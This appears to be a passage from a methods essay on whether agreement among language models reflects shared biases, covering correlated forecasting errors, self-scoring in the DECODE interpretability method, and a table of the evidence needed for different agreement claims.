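Models from different companies could share biases because they learn from much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Correlations this high can arise without shared biases, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models are compared with the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and make independent guesses around 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half of the events happen, their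 errors will still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree too much depends on the baseline. Models that all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will often agree, even if they have no other connection. Similarly, three explainers should agree about a feature that is active only on "forever", so their agreement isn't a sign of bias.

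*DECODE* acknowledges the objection and also scores each explanation by fuzzing, detection, and an embedding score, which measures whether the explanation is more similar to active texts than to inactive ones. This is the right kind of response because the scores compare explanations with the feature's activations and can expose a mistake that all the explainers share.

But the scores aren't fully independent of the explainers, because Llama wrote one of the three explanations and also produced the fuzzing and detection scores for all of them. *DECODE* argues that a model has less opportunity to favour its own writing when classifying texts than when rating quality. This is plausible, but Llama could still misread a phrase the same way when explaining and when scoring.

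Used without an expert, the scores also put 58% of the features with no coherent pattern in the well-explained category. This may be partly because the default threshold is an average score of 0.35, while guessing would get about 0.5. A more direct test would give all three explainers the same misleading examples and check whether the resulting explanations get low scores.

### The evidence each claim requires

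| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Two explanations have similar wording | A similarity well above that of random pairs from the same explainer, with the same encoder |
| Two explanations have the same meaning | Implication in both directions, from people with a good kappa or a judge with known error rates on paraphrases and hard non-matches |
| Two explanations apply to the same texts | High F1 or Jaccard overlap between their predictions on a named corpus, and much lower overlap with shuffled explanations |
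| Two explanations describe the same effect | Matching predictions about the model's output when the component is amplified, tested against random components |
| A given share of explanations agree across runs | A rate corrected for the judge's errors, with a confidence interval and test pairs drawn from the same study |
| Scores or rankings are stable | Repeated scoring with one factor changed at a time, as in the Stability Check |
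| A feature recurs in another dictionary | A match between the features' vectors, followed by a comparison of their explanations |
| Several explainers agree on a feature | A consensus score above that of explanations taken from different features |
| The agreed explanation is correct | Tests against the component's activations or effects, including texts that could prove the explanation wrong |
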